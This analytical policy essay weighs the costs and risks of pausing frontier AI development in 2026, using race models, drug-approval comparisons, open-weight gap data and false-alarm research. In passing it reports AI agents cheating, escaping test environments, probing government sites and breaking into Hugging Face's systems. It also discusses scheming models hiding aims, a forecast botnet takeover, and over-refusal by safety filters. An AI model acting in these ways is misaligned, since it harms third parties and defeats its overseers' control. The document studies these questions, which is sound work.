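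The last delay came in November, when Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks as a precaution. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

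Anthropic did not give a cost for this delay either. Any revenue lost to late pretraining would be lost months later, when the finished model would otherwise have gone on sale. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise is only weak evidence that the delay was cheap, because the same announcement called for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

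Most of these delays followed incidents or worrying behaviour, so they are evidence of what is lost during a pause, but not of how often a capability-only rule would hold back a harmless model. They may also understate the losses from a legally required pause, because the companies chose when to stop, which work to exempt and when they had done enough. A regulator might order a pause at a much worse time for the company, and the developer could not end it if the rule demanded proof that was unavailable.

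### Safeguards that cost something every day

Safeguards that a developer adds during a pause continue to use computing power after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the figure varies widely by type of work. With that average overhead, a workload that previously took ten weeks would take 12 on the same computers.

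Over a year, this workload would lose almost nine weeks of progress, compared with less than four weeks from OpenAI's August and September pauses combined. The comparison exaggerates the overall burden, because much of the company's work needs no such monitoring and the company can buy more computers. Still, a developer could lose more progress under a rule that lets models proceed with permanent monitoring than under one that makes them wait a month.

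Engineers can reduce this kind of burden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured an early version of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. The filters needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the added computing power fell to about 1% and refusals of ordinary requests to about 0.05%, or 500 per million.

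Users may find newer safeguards more annoying than those averages suggest. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped that Anthropic would tune them, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy was unlikely to be hostile to Anthropic, since he had announced a month earlier that he was joining the company, but his remark was only an impression.

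These filters target misuse, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how many models an alignment rule would hold back. Each error is also much less serious, because someone whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it or ask another model, while holding back a new model denies everyone every use of it. The filters do show that the first version of a safeguard can be a poor guide to its eventual burden.

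### The comparison with drug approval

Medicine has a longer record of what happens when people wait for proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective before a company may sell it. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug makers fees to fund faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, put a value on the earlier access and converted it into years of life. They estimated that faster review had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years, as an extreme upper limit.

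So even on unfavourable assumptions, the benefits of speeding up were about three times the harm. Estimates of delay can also leave out drugs that are never developed. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs were effective, and concluded that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists have disputed how much of that decline the law caused. If Peltzman was even partly right, some patients went without new drugs because of the law. An AI developer that expects to fail a standard of proof might similarly decide not to train the model.

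Waiting has also prevented disasters. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. While the manufacturer kept reapplying, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The delay was valuable because this evidence emerged before the drug went on general sale in the United States.

Delaying an AI model is probably less harmful than the drug studies suggest. Most people waiting for a new model already have an older one, while a patient may have no other treatment. A harmful drug mainly injures those who take it, and regulators can withdraw it, but a misaligned model could cause an irreversible catastrophe that affects everyone. Delaying a model could still do more harm than delaying a drug if the model would have sped up work on many drugs at once. The FDA can also end a wait with a clinical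 trial that measures whether the drug harms people, but no test can yet measure hidden misalignment in a highly capable model.

### Whether the extra time is useful

A delay reduces risk only if someone learns or builds something useful before it ends. Amodei argues this is why slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can study how deception, cheating and hacking arise and test ways to prevent them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

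On this view, time becomes more valuable as models improve, which gives some support to a capability threshold. Holding a weak model would waste time, but holding a strong one could teach researchers something even if it turned out to be harmless, so a false positive would have some benefit to weigh against the delay. Amodei does not want an indefinite hold, however; he wants progress to continue more slowly. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

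Amodei's account of 2023 is convincing about experiments on deceptive or scheming models, since there was little to observe, but less so about everything else a developer might do with extra time. OpenAI spent much of its two pauses in 2026 isolating workloads, cutting off internet access and extending its monitoring. Companies could have begun much of that work three years earlier, although better models later helped to test it. Amodei also has an interest in the conclusion that his company was right not to slow down in 2023 and is right to slow down now.

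Anthropic had already delayed a model for safety by then. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's account that the company withheld the first version of Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race, and released it only after a competitor had moved first. He said the choice had a clear business cost and that "probably the world gained a few months". By his later argument, those months were worth little for alignment experiments, though they may have been useful for other preparations.

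The extra time a pause gives safety researchers also shrinks if the developer catches up afterwards. A company that trains faster after a six-week pause might release its next model only two weeks late. Customers would then lose less, but safety researchers would gain only two extra weeks before that model arrived.

Researchers need access to capable models to use the time as Amodei suggests. If a rule only delays release or further training, they can keep studying the model that triggered it, under suitable controls. But if the rule also forbids internal use, they have to work with weaker models, which may not show the behaviour they most need to understand.

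## Would strict requirements hand the lead to less careful developers?

A strict requirement could hand the lead to less careful developers if it binds only one company and lasts longer than that company's lead. The pauses of 2026 were short, and there is little sign they had this effect. But a rule that requires proof nobody can yet provide might hold a model back for years, and by one measure the best Chinese model that anyone can download is only about three months behind the best American one.

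### How total risk can rise

A careful developer would lose its lead in steps. It holds back its new model while its rivals release theirs on schedule. Some customers switch to the better product, and investors follow. With less revenue, the developer buys less computing power, so its next model is weaker than it would have been and more customers leave.

The developer also loses influence over safety. Its researchers can no longer study the most capable models, because another company has them. People who want to work at the frontier take jobs elsewhere, and officials drafting rules have less reason to ask for the developer's advice.

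Suppose a careful developer does 60% of all high-stakes AI work and a careless rival does the other 40%. Each percentage point of work carries one unit of risk if the careful developer does it and three if the rival does, so the total risk is 60 + 120 = 180 units. A rule that covers only the careful developer halves its risk per point but delays its model, and half its customers move to the rival, taking 30 points of work with them. The total risk is then 15 + 210 = 225 units, 25% more than before the rule.

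Whether total risk falls depends on how many customers leave. In this example, it falls if the careful developer keeps more than 48 of its 60 points. If the rule covered both companies, halved both rates and moved no customers, the total would fall to 90.

Customers do have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Both are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run them. A customer who switched to one could keep using it without its developer's permission, and no regulator could easily withdraw it.

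### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on safety to win. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

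A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

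s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. A larger µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three states of knowledge.

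| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every race in the table, more knowledge either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while one that knows nothing has less reason to. This is a problem for proposals that developers compare their models' abilities openly, as OpenAI's chief scientist began to do using perplexity. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

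Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. AI already has many teams. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

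The model can also be applied to a rule that forces only the leader to be completely safe, a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not study. Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.6 ahead. Without the rule, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the rule fixes the leader's safety at 1, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to about 60%.

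If the leader is only 0.3 ahead, though, the same rule lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to about 30%. Without the rule, the leader would drop most of its precautions to stay ahead of its close rival, whereas under the rule the rival needs to cut only a few of its own to win. Holding back one developer can therefore reduce total risk even when that developer loses the race.

These figures come from a model of a single race with one prize, but real developers release AI systems every few months and share the market. The model also assumes that every team has the same values, so the trailing team drops only as many precautions as it needs to win. A careless rival might take no precautions, and losing the lead to it would then be much worse.

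People seem to respond to a rival's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified race in pairs. Safe work moved a player forward one step a round. Unsafe work moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but it raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

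The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe work just after their opponent had. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were risking only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never joined the race.

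### Why a careful company might not wait alone

Anthropic used this reasoning when it stopped promising to reduce its own models' risks regardless of what other developers did. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore weakened a firm promise because of a danger it expected but had not seen, much as a capability-only trigger restricts a model before it has caused harm.

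Anthropic would lose little by waiting in the two situations where its policy still requires a delay. When it has a clear lead, nobody is close enough to overtake it. When all its competitors can already make a strong safety argument, it might lose customers by waiting, but only to careful developers.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add for the same effort or less, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match it, though it may not delay a model to do so. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether any of these conditions holds. Its commitments to delay apply only when the evidence is clear or strong, so the company can continue when it lacks that information.

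Greenblatt goes further and argues that a company notably more responsible than its rivals usually shouldn't pause alone, even if it can't show that its AI is safe. He expects such a pause would have to last many years, so the company would fall behind the frontier. It would also lose the chance to use its own powerful AI to reduce the dangers that other developers create. He would judge a pause imposed on every major developer quite differently.

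The argument is reasonable for a company that really is more careful and uses its lead to make others safer. But any company can believe this about itself, and Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. If five developers each refuse to wait because the other four are worse, at least four of them are mistaken. A company that follows this argument can also do very little safety work that a rival would not. Greenblatt expects that even responsible companies will have to spend their resources much as their competitors do, with short delays and a modest share for safety.

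He thinks some companies would stop and concentrate on warning the public if their leaders believed the risk of existential catastrophe was above 50%. He thinks they probably would not stop if their leaders believed the risk was 5% a year.

### What rivals did during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether pausing lets rivals take the lead. The clearest case of a rival moving ahead is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the day counts in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Anthropic released it on about 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause. OpenAI's customers had GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, so any disadvantage to them lasted at most ten days. Anthropic had also almost certainly trained most of Fable 5.1 before it knew about the pause.

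Customers lost nothing immediately in the late September pause. 刘 reported that OpenAI stopped only internal work and that ChatGPT and its service for other companies' software kept running. Anthropic did not use the pause to advance at full speed. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after finding that its own models had escaped from test environments. When OpenAI then also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Beaumont described the decision as part of a broader industry push to slow down.

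Anthropic's delay came late in the year, so there has been little time to see any effect. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, but Ergo only matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 175 days earlier.

The record suggests that a leading company can stop some of its work for two weeks without losing its position to a careless one. It doesn't show that displacement is harmless, because the pauses were short, the nearest rivals had similar worries, and the effects of delayed training may not have appeared yet. No frontier developer has paused for as long as a legal requirement to prove alignment might delay it.

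### How many months the followers trail

A developer worried about careless rivals needs to know how far behind they are. For the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

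The gap at release has risen and fallen over the past two years. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so their true lead is probably longer.

Other comparisons put the followers further back. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by more than half a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks covering security, science, mathematics and software. A Mozilla study, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found a shorter gap.

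| Source | Follower | Abilities compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's study | Chinese open-weight models | Several benchmarks | 4 months |
| Raschka | Ergo (United States) | General | 177 days |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 (China) | Five fields | About 8 months |

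How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. When it came out in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, and it beat the best American models at building web pages. A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

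The same tests support the worry about less careful developers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks. It also completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it initial access. A model well behind the frontier can still be useful to criminals and impossible to recall.

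These gaps give a rough idea of how long a developer can wait. If Moonshot kept up its pace, a six-week delay by the American leaders would use up nearly half of the 93 days, and a four-month delay would use up all of them. If only one American company waited, it would lose the lead much sooner to another American company. That company might be about as careful, in which case the loss would hurt the first company's shareholders but change the risk very little.

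### Whether the followers would slow down too

The arithmetic above assumes that a Chinese developer would keep its pace while American ones waited. But in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Part of the reason is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the American models were weaker, Chinese companies would learn less from them, and any models or algorithms they stole would also be worse.

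Let G be the follower's gap, D the leaders' delay, and k the share of that delay that passes to the follower because it has less to copy. After the delay,

new gap = G − (1 − k) × D

If the leaders were 93 days ahead and were delayed by 180 days, a follower that copied nothing from them (k = 0) would end up 87 days ahead. If half the delay passed on to the follower, the leaders would stay 3 days ahead, and if 80% did, they would stay 57 days ahead. Nobody has measured k, the share of the delay that passes on. It would probably shrink as the follower caught up, since a company has little to copy from a rival that is no better. But for the same reason, a company that relied entirely on copying could never take the lead.

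Some evidence suggests that copying matters. Anthropic says Chinese developers follow so closely because of distillation and evasion of chip export controls, and believes that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking. That would make sense if the American models it learned from refused to answer questions about hacking.

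Anthropic's remedy would partly undo the AI Futures Project's argument, though. If American companies stopped distillation and theft, Chinese companies would depend on them less, so an American pause would slow Chinese progress less. The United States would then have a longer lead to use for a pause, which is probably the better position. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

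American officials have so far used the race as a reason not to slow down. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank. Later that month, President Trump refused to slow down because the United States was "leading China by a lot", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a country with a large lead can give up some of it for safety. Trump had also just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

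### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals copy it because employees and customers want it. He writes that he has asked people joining Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practices.

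This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and the experiment with paired players slightly supports it. Players whose opponent had just worked safely were more likely to switch to safe work.

Setting an example should work best for practices that rivals can copy without losing their place in the market, such as using a monitoring tool or letting in outside evaluators. A rival is unlikely to copy a company that has stopped selling new models while it searches for a proof of alignment. Amodei also concedes that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore gives a careful company a reason to stay in front, which is the same pressure that makes it hard to wait.

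### Rules for every developer

The simplest answer to displacement is to apply the rule to everyone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that companies can't do this alone because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. IFP, an American think tank, later counted more than 1,300 signatories.

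The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a senior executive of Google DeepMind. The people with the most to lose from a slowdown were therefore asking for a way to impose one on all of them. But they did not call for a pause or commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

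Lifland and colleagues drafted four ways for the government to slow all American developers together:

- It could order a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, for example by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- It could require them to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish.
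- It could let companies use a model for AI research only when its training had ended some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it.

The rules on computing power are well suited to limiting displacement, because customers keep their service and companies keep their revenue while research slows. The nine-month rule is riskier if it applies only in the United States, because Chinese developers about three months behind could then do research with stronger models than American companies were allowed to use. The authors prefer the limit on risk, which would reward a developer for a good safety argument, but they expect it to be the hardest to run well. A limit for each company would also let total risk grow with the number of companies. Greenblatt's version avoids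 this by giving the whole industry a single risk budget to divide.

A national rule still leaves out foreign developers, so the AI Futures Project would move to international limits as early as possible. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for automated AI research and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. Without verification, one side could secretly break the agreement and pull ahead of the more honest side.

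### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that try to solve the problem themselves also face a legal risk. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

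Public support for the same policy is not in itself an agreement, so the subscribers may find their case hard to prove. The case could still discourage the conversations companies would need to have to agree on shared limits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

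A company that pauses on its own avoids most of this legal risk but may lose its place to competitors. Companies that agree to pause together reduce that danger but risk being sued. A law that binds every developer would largely avoid both problems within one country, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

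## Do warnings that prove wrong make later warnings less credible?

Wrong warnings can make people less likely to act on later ones, but researchers who study tornado and hurricane warnings disagree about how often this happens. Similarly, if governments impose costly requirements on capable AI models and no dangerous misalignment appears, the public and officials may discount the next warning, even if it is correct. A rule that binds every developer in the world would prevent displacement, but it could still make later warnings less credible.

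### What the argument assumes

A requirement can make later warnings less credible only if people treat it as a prediction. Requiring assurance on the basis of capability alone doesn't imply that any particular model is misaligned, just as requiring fire exits doesn't imply that there will be a fire. But if campaigners win support for the rule by saying that catastrophe is near, people will reasonably judge the rule by whether one happens.

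People must also conclude that the danger never existed, rather than that the requirement prevented it. They must then extend their distrust to the next warning, which may come from different people with better evidence. Finally, the distrust has to change a decision. A government that no longer believes AI companies might still act on a warning from its own testing institute.

How far trust should fall depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warner is well informed or is raising the alarm about nothing. If the warner gives a probability p of disaster each time, and n warnings pass without one, then

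chance that the warner is well informed = (1 − p)ⁿ / ((1 − p)ⁿ + 1)

If someone warns of a 90% chance of disaster and none occurs, the listener's confidence should drop from 50% to 9%. If the warning was of a 5% chance, confidence should drop only to 49%, and after ten such warnings it should still be 37%. Real people may lose much more or much less confidence than this.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning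 did, which suggested that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more readily.

Simmons and Sutter had data on deaths and injuries, but not on how people responded to the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people what they had done, surveying them within a month of each event. Respondents in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

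Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from one to ten, almost 65% of these people answered one or two, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. Their answers also didn't predict whether they took action. This is puzzling because if false alarms discourage action by destroying trust, people should at least be aware of them. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their own result.

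*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, in which neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. This was a demanding test, because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Trainor and colleagues sampled the whole country but left out people in mobile homes, who face the most danger, while Lim and colleagues included almost a thousand of them.

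### Evacuations and air-raid alerts

Evacuating for a hurricane is a closer parallel to a costly rule on AI than sheltering from a tornado, because sheltering takes minutes, while an evacuation can take days and cost a family a good deal of money. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people off the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews with 271 residents of two coastal towns, conducted less than two weeks after the second storm.

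About 42% of respondents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran, even though the first evacuation had proved unnecessary. Fran was the stronger storm, which could have raised the evacuation rate despite some loss of trust. The reasons people gave are better evidence. Of the 21% who said they would stay next time, only a few mentioned false alarms, and the largest group thought their homes were safe.

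Dow and her co-author, Susan Cutter, found a "significant reduction" in the credibility of government officials. Residents still took hurricanes seriously, but they paid less attention to the governor and increasingly judged the storms for themselves from television forecasts.

Other evidence suggests that false alarms can make people less likely to heed later warnings. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on compliance in emergencies, cites many reports of people ignoring evacuation orders for hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides after several false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, the siren that warns of a dam failure has gone off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

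People can also stop responding to warnings that they still believe. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked how 17 million mobile devices moved around the time of more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter in the first months of the war and much less later. False alarms did not explain the decline, which was steepest where people had spent the longest under alert. The paper estimated that 8–15% of casualties in the later months would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. People could similarly tire of complying with an AI rule, even if every restriction under it was justified.

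### How an AI rule differs from a siren

A tornado warning is over within the hour and people can see whether a tornado came, whereas a requirement on an AI model may last for months and its false positives are hard to identify even afterwards. About a quarter of tornado warnings precede a tornado, which reminds people why the warnings exist, but an AI rule that works perfectly may provide no such reminder.

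Households have little reason to campaign against tornado warnings, but an AI company that loses revenue to a needless hold has good reason to publicise it. False alarms might therefore do more political damage in AI than in weather forecasting, although none of these studies measured that.

One finding probably does apply to AI regulation. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, most of those who understood the term volunteered an opinion about whether the warning had been reasonable. People seem willing to forgive a forecaster who had good reason to warn them, which should help a regulator who publishes the evidence behind a hold.

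### GPT-2

The standard example of a false alarm in AI is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release the full version of its language model GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, explained that OpenAI worried people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI did not predict how much of this would happen. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure" the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Meanwhile, it released a much smaller version.

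Opinion on the decision was immediately divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it as a way to take misuse seriously before models became more powerful. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the AI teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Decoder later recalled that others had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt.

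OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and in August it warned that evidence of misuse could change its plan for the largest. It released that version in November, having "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone had done it. This is fair evidence that the smaller versions were harmless, but weaker evidence about the full model, because the public had not had access to it and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

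Critics brought up the GPT-2 episode again in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, now work at Anthropic, and summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport urged people to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone had verified them independently.

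Others distinguished the two cases. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) was inclined to think OpenAI's worry had been genuine, and called it "caution born out of ignorance". The Decoder argued that Anthropic had real evidence this time, because Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI released its full model in 2019, whereas Anthropic eventually released a version of Mythos for general use, Claude Fable 5, with limits on users that *Behold Mythos!* described as unprecedented.

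The warning about GPT-2 made later warnings somewhat less credible, at least to people who were already suspicious. The effect seems to have been limited, since Newport complained that many people still took Anthropic at its word.

Later accounts have also turned OpenAI's hedged experiment with GPT-2 into a confident prediction that failed. Both Marcus and The Decoder say OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in the announcement.

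### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation but did not say how likely this was or when it might happen.

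The laboratories did not adopt the pause that the letter's signatories had called for. They went on to train far more capable models, and no AI catastrophe followed. The letter is a clearer test than most warnings because no pause took place that could have prevented a disaster. The outcome shows that the world could get through the next three years of AI development without a pause. But the signatories had not predicted a disaster in that time, so the result counts against their sense of urgency more than against any forecast.

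Amodei objects to the letter's timing because he thinks researchers had too little to study in 2023. He now wants to slow down himself, so the letter's supporters can claim that he has come to agree with them. He can reply that a warning given too early wastes attention.

There is little sign that the letter has made later warnings fail. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees still asked for the means to slow down, and the American officials who rejected a pause that year cited competition with China, not an earlier false alarm.

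### What would count as the fear not coming true?

In 2026, AI agents cheated, got out of their test environments and broke into another company's systems, as people worried about misalignment had expected. None of this caused a catastrophe, so sceptics can also claim that the year proved them right. Whether the warnings were wrong depends on whether people had warned of misbehaviour like this or of catastrophe.

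| Claim | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models will sometimes act against their developers' wishes | Years of wide use with no serious incidents | Already confirmed |
| Some capable models hide dangerous aims | Auditors whose methods reliably find planted aims search many capable models and find none | Unresolved, because the methods are not yet reliable enough |
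| Without strict requirements, such a model will cause a catastrophe | Many comparable models run for years without the requirements and without a catastrophe | No catastrophe so far, but a scheming model might be waiting |

People will eventually stop listening to a campaigner who switches from the third claim to the first whenever no catastrophe happens, and they will be right to. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they treat every incident without casualties as a false alarm. Amodei warns that the break-in at Hugging Face is "easy to dismiss" because no one was hurt.

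Amodei also made a more specific forecast in September 2026. He worried that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the break-in could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If no takeover happens by September 2027, that won't show whether he was right, because he was forecasting an ability. The agents might lack that ability, or they might have it but be better aligned or better contained. Evaluators could learn more by giving agents a large simulated network and measuring how much of it they can take over.

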